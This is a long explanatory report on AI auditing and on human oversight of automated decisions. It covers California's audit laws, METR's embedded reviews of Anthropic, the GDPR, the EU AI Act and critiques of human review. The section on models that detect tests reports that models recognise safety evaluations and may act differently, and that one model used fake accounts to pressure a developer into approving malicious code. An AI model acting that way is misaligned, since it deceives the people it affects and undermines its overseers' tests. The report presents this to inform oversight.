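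*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a supervisory body modeled on one in finance oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, which let Lamoreaux compare auditors it could inspect with those it could not in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

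### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that supply parts of such a system. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a category of assessor called an independent verification organization. These assessors must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the framework and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the two laws also set dates in 2028 and 2029, so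 the full system will take longer to put in place.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill, the June version. Under that draft, the state would have published a minimum standard for checking that a system obeys California law, and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. An auditor could have lost its registration for misrepresenting its findings, having a conflict of interest or keeping poor records. A developer would not have been liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

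The SB 813 framework is voluntary. Developers confident in their safeguards have the most reason to volunteer, so the scheme could end up examining the companies that least need it. Buyers could change that by refusing to buy from unassessed developers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence.

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, and the industry objects that separate state systems would fragment the rules. This is a fair objection to mandatory audits, since a developer might have to meet Illinois's requirement in 2028 and then pay for a different audit in the next state that requires one. It is a weaker objection to a voluntary scheme like the one in SB 813. If California's standards are good, other states may adopt them, which would reduce the fragmentation.

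Some developers now ask for more than California requires. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require third-party testing eventually but thought it was too early to settle the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that by June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing power threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would also let evaluators say publicly whether they thought a developer's redactions were appropriate.

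### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The series on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is the most detailed public record of an outside evaluator working inside a frontier developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other internal material. The following May, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then reviewed a proposed revision and said it expected the public version to change accordingly.

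In August, Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part about models acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company checked it.

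The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable an impression and had no way of knowing it.

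METR had much deeper access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work.

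The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main estimate, based on the company's internal index of benchmark scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

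These figures made it possible to check Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The report also said the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the speedup might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's S-1 disclosure about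 AI-accelerated research followed less than a week later.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts who saw everything might well have disagreed with one another.

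Preparing for an outside check can also expose what a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three intrusions by its models into other organisations' systems, which it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that, while assembling material for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts they had overlooked. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. If no outsider had asked for the files, Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident.

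In October Anthropic formalised the arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, which will publish its risk assessments, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The company says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff would use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

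In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff for the task, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

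The point about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent. The record on independence is more favourable, since METR published substantial disagreements with Anthropic in May, October and November. METR also doesn't depend on audit fees. It raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Still, outsiders can't know whether friendship softened METR's criticism, which is why accountancy rules forbid certain relationships even without proof of bias.

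Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor cannot confirm that a model is "unlikely" to cause a catastrophe the way an accountant confirms a bank balance. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside researchers could tell whether an evaluator had been careful or lenient.

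Her argument makes auditing and transparency less distinct. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, readers must trust the auditor instead of the developer. Some such trust is unavoidable when information is dangerous or commercially valuable, but the November redactions suggest how quickly the need for it can grow when the developer decides what to withhold. An independent referee could rule on disputed redactions, but neither METR's arrangement nor the Joint Commitment provides one.

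### Models that detect tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software switched on the full pollution controls only when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. Researchers in West Virginia helped expose the fraud by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI auditor faces a similar problem, because a model that has learned what safety tests look like may behave differently when it recognises one, even if no engineer programmed it to.

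The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several signs that oversight is getting harder. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's August risk report lists as one limit of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

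If a model often suspects that it is being tested, its good results are ambiguous, though this does not prove that it would behave worse in real use. During a test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If two expert teams cannot agree on why the same models improved, an auditor's certificate of good behaviour would be weaker evidence than it seems.

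Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by using believable files and tool responses, since small inconsistencies can give a test away. But they have to keep improving the tests as models get better at recognising them. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to repeat such an experiment, and even then cannot be sure of having suppressed all the relevant activity.

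Studying what models do in ordinary work is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. An auditor with access to the monitoring logs can look for misbehaviour in situations that looked less like a test. But rare behaviour may not appear in the logs, and the evidence becomes available only after people have started using the model.

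This method also depends on being able to follow what a model is doing, often by reading the reasoning text in which it plans its actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Auditors may therefore lose some of their best evidence about models as their access to companies improves.

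An auditor can check many commitments without testing a model, because they concern the company's conduct. Dated files and interviews can show whether staff completed a promised test before launch, whether a manager overruled them, and whether the company told its board. A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't affect this evidence unless the model can also edit the files.

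## The case for requiring a human to oversee AI decisions

An audit may find that a welfare agency's software wrongly flags 3% of claims as fraudulent, and the agency may then improve the software. But the fix comes too late for a wrongly flagged claimant who needs the payment for this week's rent. Supporters of human oversight want a person to review a flagged claim before the payments stop, with the power to let them continue.

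### What a person adds

The designers of a decision system must choose in advance which facts it will use, but some cases depend on other facts. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives two examples. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary sum into an apparent fraud, and an address field may be empty because the claimant has a protected address. A caseworker can recognise the typing error, or phone the claimant to ask about the address. This advantage is shrinking, since current AI models can also spot a typing error and ask a follow-up question. The guidance also acknowledges that people have biases, which may be a reason to use an algorithm.

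The argument from responsibility depends less on AI's current limits. A claimant's lawyer can question a caseworker about a refusal, and the agency can retrain or dismiss her if she did not read the file. Software has no job or reputation to lose. But signing a decision doesn't make someone responsible for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is morally responsible for an outcome only if she could affect it, knew enough about the situation and controlled her own actions. In a drone-crash experiment that fits this view, *Don't blame me* (2026) reported that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. An agency that wants someone to answer for its decisions therefore has to give that person real control over them.

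Supporters also think that the agency owes the claimant reasons. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports the Dutch authority's view that an explanation lets people check that the data are accurate and lawful, and then challenge the decision. Reasons do not strictly have to come from a human. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used their data. But that explains only how the system reached a score, while an official can also say why the score justifies a refusal. Her stated reasons may not be her real ones, but if she has to write down a ground that will survive an appeal, she has less freedom to refuse a claim arbitrarily.

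### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

An operator can ask a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". This suits decisions to refuse someone benefits or dismiss an employee, where a wrong decision does serious harm and a short delay usually does not. However, it is expensive, because the staff time needed grows with the number of decisions.

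With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Someone supervising a fleet of driverless taxis can stop a car but cannot approve every turn. The supervisor must notice a problem in time, and Sterz and colleagues warn that the job may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Armed forces that use autonomous weapons face a similar choice between approving and monitoring what the weapons do.

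Someone also has to decide whether to use the system, and for which cases. An agency's managers might exclude claims from people with protected addresses, for example. Institutional oversight can take this choice away from the operator, as in France, which prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain. Even a caseworker who reads every file carefully can't fix an unjust benefit rule. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cautions that close attention to how people review decisions can hide the larger problem that the decision itself may be unethical.

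### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Where a law permits the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Regulators can fine a company that violates the article up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined.

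Because of the word "solely", an operator may try to avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process and calling the decision human. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

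The judges worried that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

The court did not define "strongly", and because the case concerned contracts, it is less certain that the ruling covers scores used by public agencies. Still, the ruling makes an agency's own records legally important. If they show that caseworkers follow a risk score in 99% of cases, a claimant has a good argument that the score was the decision.

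### When intervention is more than a token

EU guidelines on Article 22 require human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and they forbid organisations to fabricate it. Under the more specific Dutch guidance, the reviewer should consider all relevant facts, including any the system did not use, and understand roughly how the system reaches its results. The reviewer also needs enough time and must be able to overrule the system in practice as well as on paper. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the Dutch authority that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable" (CAIDP).

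The point at which a person gets involved also affects who makes the decision. If software labels a pupil a "slacker" and a teacher then confirms the label, the software has largely made the decision. The teacher makes the decision when the software supplies attendance and homework data from which the teacher draws a conclusion.

Some systems may make meaningful review impossible. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation said nobody can properly review an algorithm's output if its data and processes are incomprehensible. The guidance suggests that caseworkers could work with colleagues who specialise in the algorithm. An Austrian administrative court has required operators to train reviewers so that they do not accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

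The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Guidance does not bind a court, but operators can learn from it what an inspector is likely to ask.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits and those that help employers hire or dismiss people.

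Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
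- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

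The standards will have to clarify much of what Article 14 requires. Sterz and colleagues point out that the article combines a very specific requirement, a stop button, with vague ones such as "properly understand". It also requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, which the caseworker with the empty address field needs to understand. The duty on automation bias is also weak, since a provider could argue that an on-screen warning makes overseers "aware" of it. If a dispute reaches court, judges will have to decide what effective oversight means.

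### California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. No other US state had such a ban when the legislature passed the bill, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

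If an employer relies primarily on a system to make a decision, a person must corroborate its output. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lists personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews among the evidence a reviewer may use. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result, and can ask for a description of the data about them that was used.

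The law also lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. In an example from the Dutch guidance, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who checked only the clock-in records would confirm that the employee was late. As introduced, the bill called for "independent verification" even where a system only assisted a decision, according to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

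Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it would have burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2026 version, SB 947, too, saying its broad definitions and undefined standards would make compliance difficult (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The objection has some merit, since the bill does not define "primarily".

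However, once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records of its reviews will struggle to do so. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but the state Labor Commissioner can seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that right.

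### Four conditions for effective oversight

Laws that require oversight to be effective or meaningful need a test for it. Sterz and colleagues start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her no such power.
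- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which requires her to be attentive and in a fit state to work.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

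The first three conditions make the overseer morally responsible. The fourth is needed because a responsible person may still do the job badly on purpose, as when a racist admissions officer overrides high scores for applicants of colour. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the degree required depends on the setting. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test whether overseers who meet the conditions catch more errors. It partly answers critics such as Ben Green, who doubt that people can supervise algorithms reliably.

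### A caseworker and a flagged claim

Suppose a woman who has fled a violent partner applies for help with her rent. Her address is confidential, so the address field is empty. The agency's software flags the claim as likely fraud and recommends suspending payment. A caseworker has to confirm or reject the recommendation.

A caseworker who reviews 20 files in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each. She has causal power because she can reject the AI's recommendation to stop a payment. She has epistemic access because the screen shows that an empty address field triggered the flag, and she has time to phone the claimant and confirm that the address is protected. She is also alert and wants to get the claim right, so she rejects the recommendation and the payment continues.

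With 140 files, she has three minutes for each. She can read the flag and glance at the form, but she doesn't have time to make the call, so epistemic access fails first. At nine in the morning she is as alert and well-meaning as before, and she can still reject the recommendation, but she doesn't know the fact that would lead her to do so. Sterz and colleagues likewise expect time pressure to limit an overseer's knowledge, and to remove her power only in extreme cases, such as when she has a split second to override.

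The other conditions may weaken later. By the afternoon she is tired and her attention slips. After months in which most flags have proved correct, she may stop looking for the exceptions, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". She still has the formal power to overrule the system, so an inspector who checked only for that power would approve the office.

A lighter caseload would not help if staff were afraid to override the algorithm. When Poland's employment service introduced a profiling algorithm, the staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm.

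### Duties an inspector can check

An agency can turn each condition into a duty that leaves evidence.

| Condition | Duty on the agency | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Let caseworkers reject a recommendation without a manager's permission | Written authority; logged overrides and whether managers reversed them; disciplinary records |
| Epistemic access | Show why the system flagged the claim; set a minimum time per case; require contact with the claimant before a suspension | Time per file; call records; results on planted errors |
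| Self-control | Limit the hours of continuous review and rotate tasks | Rosters; whether caseworkers miss more planted errors late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Set no targets for refusals or savings | Bonus rules; training material; managers' instructions |

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and to misread. If caseworkers overturn 1% of recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the caseworkers may be approving nearly everything without checking it. An inspector can find out by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations. If this review shows that 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the caseworkers caught at most one error in ten.

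Planted errors test the caseworkers more directly. The Dutch guidance suggests that organisations regularly add misleading data or false outputs to the queue and see whether reviewers object. It also suggests adding random cases the system did not flag, so reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious. Reviewers could also decide some cases before they see the system's answer, according to the guidance. An agency has to remove a planted error before it affects a real claimant.

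Records of how long a file was open need similar care, because a caseworker can leave it open while doing something else. A very short time is still informative, since nobody can read a twenty-page file in fifteen seconds.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, as happened in Poland. The agency using the algorithm should therefore bear the penalty for a poor result, and caseworkers should not be punished for honest mistakes. The guidance sets no minimum review time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. An agency can set its own minimum by timing careful reviews of each type of claim. If it publishes that minimum, an inspector can hold the agency to it.

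## The case that human oversight gives false assurance

An agency that tests its caseworkers with planted errors may find that they miss most of them, but few laws on human oversight require agencies to check. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the available research suggests people are bad at overseeing algorithms. He thinks requiring human oversight can therefore itself do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame junior staff.

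### What 41 policies require

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American software, used either to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again or to help Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

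Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Most of these also let people ask for a human review afterwards.

Another fourteen documents emphasise discretion, meaning that an official must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision if the effects are likely to be serious. All ten documents on the American tools are in this group, and in several of them the developer or agency answers fears about mistaken scores by pointing out that staff can override them.

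The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but they suggest much the same tests as the Dutch guidance: whether the overseer has the power to overrule the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant facts.

Each of these rules assumes that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and will improve on its answer when they reject it. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence for either assumption. Where official documents discuss the research, they mostly warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

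### Why Green expects reviewers to fail

A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing in a criminal court or a child welfare office, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the ban by having someone click "confirm", although the SCHUFA ruling has made that riskier in Europe. A right to human review after a decision helps only those who know about it and can wait for a correction.

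Officials with real discretion can trust software too much or overrule it badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically to jail defendants who would have been released based on their scores. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

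Green doubts that policies requiring "meaningful" human oversight do much better. Judges can already overrule algorithms, and that hasn't helped. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. An algorithm can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

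An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, yet it then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called the monitor's task impossible.

Green's best example of the resulting confusion is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and when it does, it raises the concerns about error and due process that troubled the court. Green thinks the court should have kept COMPAS out of sentencing until it was satisfied with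 the tool itself.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the software in a largely Black city when it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

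*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

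Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under American standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, the certified software still counts as having worked correctly, so only the pilot can be blamed. An AI law that approves a system because a person can override it risks shifting blame to that person in the same way.

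In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across an Arizona road. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had reportedly been streaming a television show, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

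The people in these cases did make mistakes. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The nearest human also doesn't always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the story broke, whereas reporters covering a sudden crash know little except what the people at the controls did.

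When a commitment is broken, disciplining a caseworker may be mistaken for enforcement even though the agency that made the commitment changes nothing.

### The assumptions behind weak oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. The two about the technology are that a system will only operate in the conditions it was built for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. In practice, a system may not detect that a case is unusual.

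Seven more assumptions are about how people and machines work together, including that a machine's advice does not affect human judgement, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, and that reviewers have the authority and tools to intervene. But when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are in a fit state to do it, and want to protect the people affected. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets for issuing debt notices discouraged staff from checking the notices.

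The EDPS is more hopeful than Green that these problems can be fixed. Its suggestions include having two people judge a case independently. It also points to airport security, which already uses planted errors. Software inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it.

But it agrees with Green that no reviewer can fix a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights, and it backs public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also recommends the legal scholar Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Under this approach, an organisation would justify its system in writing, rotate its overseers, have several people share oversight decisions, and answer to the courts.

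### Institutional oversight as a replacement

Green wants agencies to win approval before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report that justifies the plan. It must show that the use is not one that should be banned however accurate the software becomes, a category in which Green puts police facial recognition. It then assesses how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that particular task:

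| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm may assist only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm may assist only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

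If the agency wants staff to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, to find the main problems cheaply, and then with the professionals who will do the work. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that its staff can catch errors and that their decisions improve. It must then keep monitoring them, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing people and the algorithm together before launch.

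In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council to approve surveillance technology after discussion at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could adapt their procedure for making regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Courts can review whether they did so.

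Suppose a welfare agency wants to use the software that flagged the claimant with the confidential address. A typical oversight law would let it start as long as a caseworker confirms each suspension. Under Green's scheme, the agency would first have to test caseworkers on a set of flagged claims and show that they can pick out the innocent ones in the time they will have on the job. If it skipped the test and the software then cut off people's rent money, the managers who signed the report would be held accountable.

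The EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before using most kinds of high-risk system. They will also have to describe their human oversight and notify a regulator, but they won't have to prove that the oversight works or obtain the public's approval.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) propose something similar for American public benefits in *Rethinking the Loop*. They want benefit recipients, caseworkers and developers involved from the first discussion of whether to use AI until the agency retires the system. Their report comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people fighting benefit cuts made through technology.

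They also say more than Green about what recipients would need to take part. An oversight body that recipients can join should have the formal power to approve or reject a system, or at least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. Its members should receive help with technical documents and pay that does not count against their eligibility for benefits. If software regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the software instead of leaving caseworkers to fix each case. They suggest that an agency that cannot review decisions on time consider presuming that applicants qualify, which would give it a financial reason to employ enough reviewers.

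Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are more optimistic than Green about reviewing individual decisions. They write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but the article they cite, Green's, concluded the opposite. Later they acknowledge research showing that people struggle to judge an algorithm's advice even after training.

### Impossible, or badly designed?

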